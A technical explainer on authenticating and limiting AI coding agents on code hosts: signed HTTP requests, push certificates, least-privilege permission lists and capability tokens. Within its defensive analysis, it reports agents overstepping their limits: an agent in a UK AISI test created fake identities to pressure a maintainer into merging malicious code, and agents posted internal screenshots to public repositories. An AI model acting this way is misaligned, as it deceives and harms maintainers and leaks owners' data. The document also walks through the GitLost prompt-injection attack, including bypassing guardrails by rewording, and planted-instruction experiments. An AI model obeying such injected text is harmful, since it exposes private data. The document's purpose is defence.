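Giving an agent read access can also be dangerous. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes GitLost, a proof of concept that Noma Security disclosed in July 2026. In it, an outsider uses a public issue to steer an agent that can read other repositories, including private ones, and post public comments. The outsider can then extract private material through those comments without stealing a credential.

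GitHub delays and filters what the agent writes. While the agent runs, its proposed changes go into a buffer. After it finishes, other software checks that the workflow permits each kind of action, enforces limits such as three pull requests per run, and removes secrets and unwanted links. These filters stop floods of spam and some leaks, but a well-disguised back door could get through. Bu (2026), on the IETF group's mailing list, makes a modest case for separating the model from the component that uses its credentials. Even if an injection confuses the model, that component still has a narrower set of rules to enforce.

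### One actor with many keys

Two valid signatures from different keys can come from the same person or agent, because anyone can easily generate thousands of key pairs. Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. If acme required two approvals for each merge and counted each key as a separate approver, one person with two agents could supply both.

In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. A human maintainer refused. This was the most serious case in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), which covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which the models had open internet access and the developers' misuse filters were off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions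 aimed at real people and organizations. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and could not say how likely such behaviour is outside these conditions.

Separate keys would not have exposed the deception, since each fake account could have had its own valid key. Different agents also used the same accounts, because one agent left instructions for reusing its accounts and later agents found and used them.

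Sponsorship lets the host count the people behind the agents. If acme requires two approvals from agents with different sponsors, approvals from Ana's planning and testing agents together count as one. This works only if the host verifies that the sponsors are real and distinct. Sponsorship also doesn't cover agents registered as ordinary human users, so a host that checks only declared agents gives dishonest operators a reason not to declare theirs.

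An agent can also prove that it belongs to `acme.example` by having its public key published on that site. The AT Protocol community has a related scheme in which the agent publishes a record naming its operator and the operator publishes one confirming it. Others are supposed to trust the claim only if the two records match. Both methods stop a stranger from falsely claiming that acme runs an agent. But an attacker can buy a domain and put any number of agents under it, or control both the agent and its supposed operator.

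A host could also limit each sponsor to a set number of agents. A limit of 25 would allow the team with 20 configured agents, but not 500 new identities a day. Stolen accounts, such as those in the wfx-loot campaign, would weaken any limit of this kind.

All these checks have drawbacks for honest people. Some contributors use pseudonyms for good reasons, and a public list of sponsors would reveal who runs which agents. Domain checks exclude volunteers who don't own a domain. Subramanian and Sengupta show how a wallet can protect privacy with fresh identifiers for each service, so that an airline and a hotel can't link a traveller's bookings. On a code host, the same feature would help one person pose as several reviewers.

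A reasonable compromise is to let agents without a verified sponsor report issues and propose changes, but not to count their approvals or give them write access. The host could verify sponsors privately and show maintainers only whether two agents share a sponsor. Neither measure would stop fake accounts from arguing with a maintainer, as they did in the AISI case.

### Choosing names that people can recognise

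People also need to recognise an agent in a discussion, and few will compare 50-character identifiers. GitLab's *Agent Identity for the Duo Agent Platform*, a design discussion, considered two ways to name agents that users summon by typing `@` and a name. One was a global account such as `@claude`, which would work across the whole platform and be easy to remember. But any user might claim the name first, to impersonate the product or to keep others from using it. A security flaw in one global account could also affect every GitLab.com user.

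The alternative was an account for each group of projects, such as `@claude-myproject`. This limits the damage from a compromised account and lets different groups use similar names, but the names are harder to remember and the agents are harder to find.

For its first version, GitLab chose to build each account name from the group's name, the workflow's name and a unique identifier. A group owner has to add the agent before a project maintainer can enable it. This makes it much harder for a stranger to take over a name inside acme's group. Someone could still create another group with a similar name, so permissions should depend on the account's fixed identifier. Under Carleton's draft, a service likewise must never use a display name to decide what an agent may do.

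## Signing requests to the code host

The coding agent now has a name, a key pair and a signing program that holds the private key. The signing program attaches a fresh signature to each request instead of sending a bearer token. This signature, called proof of possession, shows that the sender controls the private key.

Agents reach a code host mostly over HTTP, the protocol of the web. An HTTP request has a method (such as GET to read something or POST to create it), a host name, a path that identifies the resource, header lines and often a body containing data. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), usually called RFC 9421, defines a standard way to sign these requests. The standard leaves several decisions to each service, including which parts of a request a signature has to cover.

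### From a request to a signature

Signing the raw text of the request would be simpler, but the signature would often fail because many requests pass through proxies, which are servers that filter or distribute traffic. HTTP allows proxies to reorder headers, add new ones and convert the request to another version of the protocol. So the signer and the host each write out the chosen parts in a fixed format, working from their own copy of the request. If those parts haven't changed, both produce the same text.

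Suppose the coding agent has pushed its repair to `fix-418` and wants to open a pull request. Before signing, its request looks like this:

```
POST /repos/acme/shop/pulls HTTP/1.1
Host: api.codehost.example
Content-Type: application/json

{"title":"Apply discount codes once","head":"fix-418","base":"main"}
```

In the body, `head` is the branch with the repair and `base` is the branch it should join.

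The signing program first chooses which parts of the request the signature will cover, here the method, the host name, the path, the query (anything after a question mark in the address), the content type and the body. If the request also carries a capability token in a header, the program should cover that header too, so that nobody can replace the token.

The standard provides no direct way for a signature to cover a body, so the program hashes the body and puts the result in a `Content-Digest` header, which the signature can cover like any other header.

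Next, it writes the chosen parts into a text called the signature base. The digest below is invented and shortened, and the last entry is really a single line:

```
"@method": POST
"@authority": api.codehost.example
"@path": /repos/acme/shop/pulls
"@query": ?
"content-type": application/json
"content-digest": sha-256=:m4Tq...x0E=:
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path" "@query"
  "content-type" "content-digest");created=1796464800;
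  expires=1796464860;nonce="Vb3kQ9zLw2TnR7xa";keyid="acme-coding-3"
```

The authority is the host name, plus a port number if the address uses a non-default one. The last entry lists the covered parts and describes the signature. Its two times are given in seconds since the start of 1970, so this signature was created at 10:00 UTC on December 5, 2026, and expires a minute later. The key ID refers to the third key the host has registered for the coding agent.

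The nonce is a random value used only for this request. *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures* (Salowey and Sheffer, 2026) adapts the standard to workload identities and recommends at least 96 random bits, which fit in 16 characters like these.

The program signs the whole signature base with the private key and adds two headers to the request. `Signature-Input` repeats the contents of the base's last entry, and `Signature` holds the signature. The program doesn't send the signature base itself.

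When the request arrives, the host checks that the signature covers everything its rules require and hasn't expired. It uses `acme-coding-3` to look up the coding agent's public key, rebuilds the signature base from the request, and uses the key to verify the signature. It then hashes the body, compares the result with `Content-Digest`, and checks that the nonce hasn't been used before. If all these checks succeed, the host has identified which agent's key signed the request and can decide whether that agent may open a pull request.

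The host should take the signature algorithm from its own record of the key, because an attacker can write anything in the request. Backman and colleagues describe an attack that uses HMAC, a scheme in which both sides share one secret. The attacker signs a request with the agent's public key as the secret and labels the signature as HMAC. A badly written host then checks the signature with the same public key and accepts the forgery.

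A more ordinary failure is that somebody turns off the checks while fixing another problem and forgets to turn them back on. Genuine requests still work, so nobody notices, which is why Backman and colleagues recommend testing with invalid signatures as well as valid ones.

### Three attacks on the pull request

An attacker first has to get the request. TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, hides it in transit. But proxies often decrypt traffic to inspect or route it, and some write it to logs. Suppose the attacker controls one of these proxies.

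**Changing the body.** The attacker changes `"head":"fix-418"` to `"head":"eve:fix-418"`, which refers to a branch in the attacker's copy of the repository. If this worked, Ana would see a pull request from her coding agent that contained the attacker's code. The content digest prevents this, because it no longer matches the body if the attacker leaves it unchanged, and if they update it, the signature no longer matches the signature base.

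If the signature didn't cover `Content-Digest`, the attacker could change the body and the digest together. The attacker could also change the body alone if the host verified the signature but didn't hash the body and compare the result with the digest, because the signature covers only the digest in the header.

**Sending the request again.** Ana closes the pull request because the repair is wrong, and the attacker sends an exact copy of the original request to open it again. This would mostly be a nuisance, but a copied request to delete a branch could destroy work if the team had reused the branch's name. The host accepts each nonce only once, so it would reject both copies.

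The time limit keeps the host's list of nonces short. A host that receives 10,000 signed requests a second, each valid for a minute, has to store about 600,000 nonces. Without a time limit, it would have to store every nonce for as long as the key was valid. If the host didn't check nonces, the attacker could resend the copied request until it expired or, if it had no time limit, until Ana replaced the key. The host should also set its own maximum age for signatures, since the signer chooses the expiry time.

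Large hosts run many servers, and an attacker may be able to send the copy to a server that hasn't seen the nonce. Keeping the servers' lists of nonces synchronised can be difficult, so Salowey and Sheffer make replay checks optional and don't require servers to share their lists. A code host's servers should share them at least for requests that change something.

Nonces don't prevent accidental duplicates. If the connection drops before the host replies, the signing program has to sign the retry with a new nonce, so the host may carry out the same action twice.

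**Sending the signature to another address.** Suppose acme tries out new software on a test copy of the code host, where the agents use their usual keys. The attacker copies a request from the test host and sends it to the real one within the minute. The real host has no record of the nonce, so the request passes its replay check. The host still rejects the request, because the signature covers the authority and the agent signed the test host's name. If the signature didn't cover the authority, it would be valid on both hosts.

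The signature needs to cover the method and path for similar reasons. On many services, a program reads a comment with GET and deletes it with DELETE at the same address. If the signature left out the method, an attacker could turn a request to read a comment into one that deleted it. If it left out the path, the attacker could open the pull request in a different repository.

Covering the authority can make honest requests fail verification. A proxy in front of the host may replace `api.codehost.example` with an internal server's name, and the host then builds a different signature base. The host can avoid this by using the public name from its own settings. Salowey and Sheffer instead leave the authority out and add a signed parameter, `wimse-aud`, that names the intended recipient. The host compares it with a list of names in its own configuration, never with a name taken from the request,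 because an attacker could have written that name. The match must be exact, so an extra slash at the end causes a rejection.

An attacker can still change any part of a request that the signature doesn't cover. For example, some web software lets a header override the method, so an attacker could change the method of a correctly signed request by adding that header. Backman and colleagues advise services to trust only the signed parts and suggest removing sensitive unsigned parts before processing the request.

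### Other ways to prove possession of a key

Ordinary TLS requires only the server to prove its identity. In mutual TLS, when the connection opens, the agent also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The host then attributes everything sent over that connection to the agent. TLS protects the requests from tampering only until they reach the server that decrypts them.

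With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), a 2023 extension to OAuth, the agent sends its access token along with a short signed statement of the request's method and address. The WIMSE proof token uses the same idea for workload identities. In *WIMSE Workload Proof Token*, Campbell and Schwenkschuster (2026) aim for a simple format that could also work outside HTTP.

| | What the agent signs | What happens if a proxy decrypts the traffic | What the host must remember |
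|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS | The opening of the connection | The host authenticates the proxy, not the agent | Nothing for each request |
| DPoP | Method, address without the query, time, hash of the access token | The proof still works, but the proxy can change the query or body | IDs of recent proofs |
| WIMSE proof token | Recipient's address without the query, expiry time, hash of the agent's credential | The proof still works, but the proxy can change the method, query or body | IDs of recent proofs |
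| Message signature | The parts the host requires, including the body's hash | The signature still works if the proxy leaves those parts alone | Recent nonces |

Message signatures are the best fit for a code host's ordinary requests, because the body often contains the most important details, such as the branch names in the pull request. With DPoP or a WIMSE proof token, the attacker's proxy could have changed `fix-418` to `eve:fix-418` without invalidating the proof. Campbell and Schwenkschuster acknowledge that their WIMSE token doesn't protect against a malicious proxy. Salowey and Sheffer consider the tokens simpler but say message signatures protect the request better.

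Mutual TLS works well where the agent connects directly to the host. If a proxy decrypts the traffic and the host needs to authenticate the agent itself, *Workload Authentication Using Mutual TLS* (Salowey and Rosomakho, 2026) recommends adding a proof token or message signature. Kasselman and colleagues note that many systems already combine mutual TLS with this second layer.

Whichever method the host chooses, it mustn't accept a bearer token as a substitute on the same request, because a thief with the token could then ignore the signature requirement. Campbell and Schwenkschuster prevent this by putting their proof in the `Authorization` header, where a bearer token would normally go, since a request can have only one such header.

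The host can also sign its responses, which matters because agents act on what they read. A malicious proxy could tell the testing agent that a failed test had passed. In Salowey and Sheffer's design, a signed response includes the nonce from the request, so the proxy can't substitute the response to a different request. The agent must request a signed response and reject an unsigned one, because otherwise the proxy could remove the signature. Long or streamed responses, such as a large test log, may be impractical to sign.

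### What is different about a Git push

The coding agent sent at least two HTTP requests to push its commits, then a single small one to open its pull request. During a push, Git first fetches a list of the host's branches and the commit each one points to. It then sends a POST request containing the branch updates and a packfile, a compressed bundle of the new commits and files. The signing program has to sign each request separately.

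The second request is awkward to sign because its body can be very large. Git often starts sending a large packfile before finishing it, but the signing program can't put a hash of the body in a header until it has the whole body. The standard allows the signature to follow the body, but Backman and colleagues recommend against this because proxies may drop anything sent after the body. The signing program therefore has to store the complete packfile and hash it before sending anything.

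A large upload can also take longer than the signature remains valid. At 20 megabits a second, a 2-gigabyte packfile takes more than 13 minutes, but the sample signatures in Salowey and Sheffer's draft are valid for about five. The host could check the expiry time when the headers arrive, then add the new commits to the repository only after it has received and checked the whole body.

Standard Git software doesn't sign its HTTP requests this way, so the host has to supply an add-on. Gitlawb, an open-source Git service for agents and developers, supplies one.

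#### Pushing over SSH

With SSH, the agent doesn't have to hash a large body in advance. When the connection opens, the agent proves that it holds its private key, and SSH then protects everything sent over that connection. If the coding agent has its own SSH key, the host can identify it and check whether it may update `fix-418`, which is often enough for access control.

But the agent signs only when it opens the connection. It doesn't sign a statement that it moved `fix-418` from one commit to another, so if Ana later disputes a push, she has only the host's log as evidence. SSH also doesn't cover actions outside Git, such as opening a pull request or commenting on an issue, which usually go through the host's HTTP interface.

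#### Signed push certificates

Git's own record of a push is called a push certificate. When the coding agent runs `git push --signed`, Git writes a text that gives the pusher, the destination and the time. The text also lists each branch the push would change, with its current commit and the commit it should point to afterwards. The agent signs this text with its own key, and Git sends it with the push. Push certificates work over both SSH and HTTP.

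The host supplies a nonce for the certificate before the push. It computes the nonce from the time and a secret, so it can verify the nonce later without storing it. Even without the nonce, an attacker usually could not reuse an old certificate, because the branch no longer points to the old commit listed in it.

The host must turn on signed pushes, and it needs software that checks each certificate and saves a copy. If the host doesn't support signed pushes, `git push --signed` fails. Git's `if-asked` setting sends an unsigned push to such a host instead. An agent that relies on this setting may leave no certificate, so Ana should make the signature mandatory if she wants a complete record.

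### Signed commits, pushes and requests

Suppose the coding agent signs the commit that repairs the pricing function, and the testing agent pushes it to `fix-418` along with a new test. The commit's signature proves that the coding agent's key signed that exact version of the code and the history leading up to it. It doesn't prove who put the commit on the branch, or when. The push certificate shows that the testing agent's key authorized the change to `fix-418`, and when.

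The difference matters if someone moves a branch backwards. An attacker with write access could reset `fix-418` to an older commit that still had the fault. If the coding agent had signed that commit, its signature would still be valid, but a push certificate would show which key authorized the reset.

A signed request can cover actions that create no commit, such as closing an issue or approving a pull request. It is also the best evidence of who asked for a change when the host does the Git work itself. If someone merges a pull request by clicking a button, for example, the host typically creates the merge commit, so the commit can't carry that person's signature. Only a signed request would link the merge to that person's key.

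A signed HTTP request can also prove who made a push, because its body includes the branch updates. But checking the signature later requires the exact body, including the packfile. A push certificate is much easier to keep because it is only a few lines long and doesn't depend on the packfile.

### Valid signatures on unwanted requests

A valid signature proves which key signed the request, but not that the agent was doing what its sponsor wanted. The coding agent's requests would pass all of these checks even if a prompt injection had led it to push a back door, or if it had misunderstood issue 418 and rewritten the whole checkout page. Ana can trace these requests to the agent's key, but the host can block them only if they exceed the permissions she has given that key.

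## Deciding how little access a coding agent needs

Because the host can now distinguish the coding agent from Ana, she can give the agent its own permissions. Under the principle of least privilege, an actor gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it.

Copying Ana's own permissions to the agent is riskier than it looks, even though the agent is doing her work. Shajari (2026) explains in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that companies can give employees wide access partly because other things restrain them, such as professional judgement, supervision and the prospect of losing their jobs. Ana could push untested code to every repository she maintains, but she doesn't. An agent has no job to lose, so its permissions have to provide more of the restraint.

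### A permission list for issue 418

To write the list, Ana follows the coding agent through its task, from reading the issue to the last push, and notes what the agent accesses at each step.

| | What the coding agent needs | What Ana's classic token allows |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | acme/shop | Every repository Ana can change |
| Branches | Read all, push to `fix-418` | Push to any branch, including `main` where administrators can bypass its rules |
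| Other actions | Read issue 418 and test results, open one pull request and reply to comments on it | Edit or close any issue, approve and merge pull requests |
| Secrets | None | Any repository secret that a workflow can read |
| Network | The code host and one package registry | No limit |
| Duration | Until the pull request closes, or three days at most | No expiry date |

The secrets row is the hardest to enforce. The wfx-loot and Gheist attackers both obtained secrets by making a workflow run their code. Ana can block the direct route by not letting the agent change workflow files. But the automated tests also run the pricing function, which the agent has to rewrite, and a malicious version could read any secret available to the test job. So Ana should keep secrets out of the jobs that test `fix-418`.

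The restriction in the network row has a similar gap. It stops the agent from sending data to a stranger's server, but anyone can publish on the code host, so data could still leak there.

For the last row, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) argue in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* that permissions should last as long as the task, regardless of how long the session or machine runs. If the coding agent keeps running and takes on issue 419, it should lose its access to `fix-418`. In their design, each task gets a short-lived lease that can only narrow what the user authorized.

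*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which a team can set such limits: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, what the tool acts on, how much data comes back, and what a helper agent receives. Much of Ana's list concerns what the tool acts on. The coding agent and an attacker both need to push, but to different places.

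### Permissions that are too coarse

Hosts often can't express a list this precise. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that an OAuth scope names a kind of operation. A bank's scope can let an agent make transfers, but it can't limit the agent to sending $100 to Bob. Similarly, GitHub's fine-grained tokens can limit the coding agent to the acme/shop repository, but not to one branch or issue in it.

A single permission can also combine a harmless action with dangerous ones. Until October 2026, an agent using an app or fine-grained token needed GitHub's `repository_administration:write` permission to create a repository, and that permission also allowed it to delete repositories or transfer them to another owner. According to GitHub (2026), some administrators rejected apps that asked for the permission, and others had to accept the risk. The new `repository_creation:write` permission allows only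 creation, although whoever creates a repository also gets access to it.

Developers also request more access than they need when the service offers narrower permissions. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with the smallest set that would support their advertised tools. They found six connectors with too much access. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised only tools for reading email but could also change and delete it. Its permissions covered 50 Gmail operations, although a set covering 32 would have been enough.

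Ana can partly make up for GitHub's coarse permissions with branch rules, and can limit the agent further by having the signing program reject pushes to any branch except `fix-418`. Another option is to write the limits into the agent's token, so that the host itself enforces them.

### The confused deputy

Narrow permissions matter most when an agent works for one party and reads text written by another. Suppose the planning agent can read both acme/shop, which is public, and acme/payments, which is private. Eve, an outsider, opens an issue in acme/shop asking for a reply that quotes the discount rules in acme/payments.

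If the planning agent does as she asks, it sends the host two requests, one to read the file and one to post the comment. The agent has permission for both, so the host allows them, and Eve reads a file that the host would not have shown her. The agent is then a confused deputy because it uses its own authority to act for Eve.

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) explain in *Authority Is Not a String* why coding agents are prone to this. The software that runs the agent has the user's privileges, but the model chooses which files and commands to use them on. Anyone who can influence the model's choice can therefore use those privileges.

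The classic remedy is to make the requester supply the permission along with the name of the file. Eve has no capability for acme/payments, so she would have nothing to supply. This works well for ordinary programs, which can keep each caller's permissions apart, but less well for an agent that also holds its own capability, because Eve's text may lead the model to use it.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents. It found that these frameworks let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default don't check whether each call is authorized.

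### Checking both the agent and the person

GitLab reduces the problem with composite identity, which it introduced in January 2025. The agent has its own service account, and its token also names the person who gave it the task. GitLab's *Composite Identity* requires both the service account and that person to have access to the resource.

| Agent's account has access | Person has access | Result | Example |
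|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Allowed | Ana asks the planning agent to read issue 418 |
| Yes | No | Refused | A trainee asks it to summarize a private project |
| No | Yes | Refused | Ana asks it to read a confidential issue that is closed to agents |
| No | No | Refused | A trainee asks it to read that same issue |

The trainee's first request is another example of the confused deputy problem, one of the risks GitLab (2025) gave as a reason for the scheme. With an ordinary service account, the agent could read the private project and pass its contents on. Composite identity prevents this by limiting the agent to what the trainee could open directly.

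The rule limits the agent to the overlap between two sets of permissions, which can still be very large. Suppose the planning agent's account can read 40 repositories, including the 2 that the trainee can read and the 35 that Ana can read. The agent can then read 2 repositories when it works for the trainee and 35 when it works for Ana, although issue 418 needs only one. Composite identity therefore gives the least protection when the agent works for users with the most access, which is also when it could do the most damage. GitLab advises customers to give their agents' accounts tightly limited access, which shrinks the overlap for everyone.

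The rule also checks the access of the person who started the task, not of the people who wrote what the agent reads. If Ana asks the planning agent to go through the new issues, and one from Eve requests the payments file, the host checks Ana's access and allows the request.

### GitLost

Noma Security's GitLost attack worked in much the same way. In *GitLost*, Sasi Levi explains that the vulnerable workflow started when somebody assigned an issue and that its agent had read access across the organization.

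The researchers opened an issue in a public repository that looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the README files from the public repository and a private one, then posted both in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi got past them by trying variations until one with the word "Additionally" worked.

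Cross (2026) writes in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* that the attack took no coding skill, but that nobody had reported a confirmed real case as of September.

**Limiting the agent's read access to the public repository would have prevented the leak.** The model would still have followed the instructions in the issue, but the host would have refused its request for the private file. Removing the agent's ability to comment publicly would also have worked. *GitInject* (2026), a study of automated code review, uses the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out. An agent that answers public issues has to read untrusted text, so the team has to remove one of the other two.

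A separate key for the agent, signed requests or a recorded sponsor would have made no difference, because the right agent read the private file, using access its owner had given it. *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub* (Cross, 2026) makes the same point about identity and access management in general. Composite identity would have helped only if the host had treated the issue's author as the person behind the task. If the host had used the employee who set up the workflow instead, it would have allowed the agent to read the file.

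The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the flaw has no fix in code, while Cross wrote in August that GitHub had patched it. A patch might block the known wordings, but an agent with organization-wide read access would still be exposed to new ones.

### The 13,000 screenshots

The second case had no attacker. In September 2026, researchers at Glow Labs reported finding more than 13,000 internal company images that AI coding agents had posted in public GitHub repositories. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the images came from developers at more than 300 organizations and that some showed customers' billing records and unreleased features.

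The developers had asked their agents to prove that a change to a user interface worked. GitHub accepts image uploads in pull requests only through the browser, and the agents worked from a command line, so some of them put the screenshots in a public repository and linked to them. Glow Labs saw the same behaviour when it gave Claude Code a private copy of Minesweeper to work on. The agent couldn't attach its screenshots, so it created a public repository to hold them.

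The workaround also spread. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved it as a reusable skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

Ana's permission list would have blocked this, because it lets the agent push only to `fix-418` and doesn't let it create repositories. A network limit wouldn't have helped, since the images went to GitHub, which the agent has to reach. But the list protects Ana only if the agent can't find another credential. In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories that employees had created under their own usernames. An agent that runs on Ana's laptop and can use her login there could also put images in a repository under her username, even if its own key doesn't allow it.

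Signing each agent's requests with its own key would not have kept the images private, because an agent allowed to create public repositories would still have created them, under its own name. Composite identity would also have allowed the request if the agent's account had that permission, since the developers were entitled to create repositories. Separate identities might have made the images easier to find afterwards.

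Banning public uploads without offering an alternative would also leave the agent unable to do what the developer asked, and likely to look for a workaround. A team with such a ban should give its agents a private place to put screenshots where reviewers can open them.

### Read-only agents with separate write jobs

By default, agents in GitHub Agentic Workflows have read-only access. They propose changes, and a separate job with permission for only that kind of change carries them out. The coding agent could therefore propose a change to the pricing function without holding a credential that can write to acme/shop.

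InfoQ reports that these protections don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. If a team gives the agent's own job write permission, an injected agent can push a change without another job checking it first. Custom jobs, which the team adds to the workflow, run with whatever permissions the team gives them. Suppose Ana adds a job that uses the agent's files and a cloud password to publish a preview of the shop. The agent never holds the password, but its files could contain code that reads the password.

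Read-only access doesn't stop an agent from revealing what it reads. Cross lists read-only tokens and a scan of the agent's output among the defences that GitLost got past. In that case, the agent read a file and the workflow posted a comment, and both had permission to do so. Teams that rely on the default still have to decide which repositories the agent can read.

### Narrowing permissions automatically

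Writing a list for every issue could take Ana longer than some of the repairs. Letting the agent choose isn't a good alternative. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than they needed in over 30% of cases. Researchers have therefore built systems that work out the permissions and enforce them outside the model.

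| | MiniScope | Progent | CapScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Requests to ten services, such as Gmail and Slack | Office, banking and travel tasks, plus a second benchmark | Five small Python repairs |
| Attacks that succeeded without it | Not measured | 39.9% and 70.3% | 47 of 75 runs |
| Attacks that succeeded with it | Not measured | 1.0% and 3.9% | 3 of 75 runs |
| Effect on tasks | Not measured | Completion about the same | 68 of 75 repairs finished, against 72 without it |

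#### MiniScope

MiniScope finds a set of permissions that covers the operations an agent plans to carry out. It counts the operations each permission allows and chooses the set with the smallest sum. Suppose a task needs to read one issue and one file. A host offers a permission for issues that allows 4 operations, one for code that allows 6, and one for the whole repository that allows 15. MiniScope chooses the first two, which add up to 10, over the third.

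A solver does this calculation, so the answer doesn't depend on a model's judgement. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the permissions instead, commercial models found the smallest set in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. They tested 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

The smallest set of permissions isn't always unique. Two permissions might both let the testing agent read test results, while one also reveals security alerts and the other deployment records. Neither is narrower than the other, so a person has to decide which extra access matters less. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope uses its cost formula to make such choices and doesn't discuss whether other answers would be equally small.

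MiniScope also relies on the user to reject a bad plan. If an injected agent plans to delete email, the solver finds the smallest permission that allows it and prompts the user to approve it. An attack that stays within permissions already granted, as GitLost did, triggers no prompt.

#### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) works at a finer level, with rules about what each tool may act on. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver then compares the old rules with the new ones. If the new rules allow nothing extra, they take effect immediately; otherwise, they need approval. A prompt injection might fool the model that writes the rules, but it can't widen them unnoticed.

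On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, Progent cut the attackers' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. Most of the attacks that still worked on the second benchmark used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues thought that even a person would struggle to tell the tools apart.

These tests used GPT-4o, an old model, and newer models may resist more of the attacks on their own. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a newer system of the same kind, let no attacks through on two benchmarks with GPT-5.4. When the two systems were compared on AgentDojo, it let through the same share of attacks as Progent and completed more tasks.

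#### CapScope

CapScope, built by Bouras and colleagues, is the closest test to Ana's situation. It runs a coordinating agent with three helpers, which run the tests, edit the code and check the result. Before any of them opens a file, a language model reads only the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. The software fixes this list as the limit for the whole task and gives each helper only its own part of the list.

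The researchers planted an instruction for the agent to run a program or write a file that the repair didn't need. They put it in one of five places, such as a README file, a code comment or the output of a test. They compared four sets of permissions, with 75 runs each.

| Permissions | Attacks that succeeded | Repairs finished | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
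| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One list for the task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| A separate list for each agent | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference, because it covered obvious dangers such as deleting everything, while the planted actions looked like ordinary maintenance. A list of allowed actions written for the task helped more. But if all the agents share one list, it has to include everything that any of them needs. An agent that only needs to run tests can then also edit the code, and a malicious message in the test output can make it do so.

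Separate lists cut the successful attacks from 33 to 3. This is the best evidence here for giving each agent its own identity, since neither CapScope nor a code host can apply different permissions to agents it can't tell apart. The model still tried to carry out the planted instruction in 34 of the 75 runs, but CapScope blocked nearly all of these attempts.

Four fewer finished repairs could easily be chance, but the records of the seven failures show what went wrong. In two runs, the predicted list left out write access to the file that needed fixing. In two more, the agent running the tests worked out the right edit but couldn't make it, and nobody passed it to the agent that could. In the last three, the agents fixed the fault but ran out of time. Blocked agents often retried, which may partly explain why runs took longer on average.

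All three successful attacks came through `AGENTS.md`, a file of project instructions that agents load automatically. Bouras and colleagues identify two ways an attack can still get through. A helper's list may allow more than its job requires, or the planted text may influence how the coordinating agent describes the job, so that the helper gets a permission the attacker wants.

The experiment used one model and five short repairs. In a large refactoring, predicting the necessary files from their names would be much harder, so the system would probably either block more honest work or allow more than it should.

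### Asking a person first

When a list turns out to be too short, somebody has to decide whether to extend it. Suppose the fault in issue 418 is really in a shared library, acme/pricing. The coding agent then needs access to a second repository, and Ana sees a prompt to allow it.

According to Zhu and colleagues, some current products ask for approval before every action, some only before risky ones, and others once at the start or never. Asking every time gives Ana the most chances to catch a mistake, but it also tires her, and she may then approve everything without reading it.

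The MiniScope paper simulated three months of requests to a Gmail agent to estimate how many prompts people would get. MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was, or 90 to 300 prompts per 500 requests. One simulated user got four times as many prompts when the system asked about each operation separately. The simulated users never got tired, so the simulation can't show how carefully real people would read the later prompts.

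Progent asks for approval much less often, since only 6% of its rule changes expanded the agent's permissions. The 1.0% attack rate on AgentDojo comes from a setting that approved every change automatically, like a user who always clicks "yes". The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion. Most of the protection on that benchmark therefore came from the rules, and careful review added a little more. A careless "yes" could do much more harm if the agent had broad permissions and no such rules.

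Prompts work best when they are rare and easy to judge. "Create a public repository and upload two screenshots?" is a good prompt, and it might have stopped many of the leaks that Glow Labs found. Ana would rightly approve "Read README.md?" hundreds of times, which makes it a poor prompt. A sensible policy is to let the agent work uninterrupted inside its list and to ask Ana only when it needs something outside the list or before it makes something public.

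The host or the signing program should generate the approval prompt and show the exact request in it. If the agent wrote the prompt, injected instructions could make it describe a leak as a routine upload.

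## Passing on part of a permission with capability tokens

Ana's list for issue 418 covers what the coding agent needs, but the planning agent decides when to bring in a coding agent. If the planning agent holds a capability token, it can issue the coding agent a narrower token without asking Ana.

Attenuation is the rule that each new token may narrow the permission but never widen it. Any agent in the delegation chain might try to pass on more permission than it has, so the host needs a way to check every step.

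### From capabilities to macaroons

Dennis and Van Horn described capabilities in 1966 for programs that shared one computer. The operating system stored the capabilities where programs could not alter them, so preventing forgery did not require cryptography. On a network, the holder keeps the token and could try to edit it. A 1990s design called SPKI/SDSI prevented this with digital signatures. Its certificates granted a permission directly to a public key, and the key's owner could sign another certificate to pass the permission on. IETF's *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), a draft that applies signed chains to AI agents, names SPKI/SDSI as its ancestor among internet standards.

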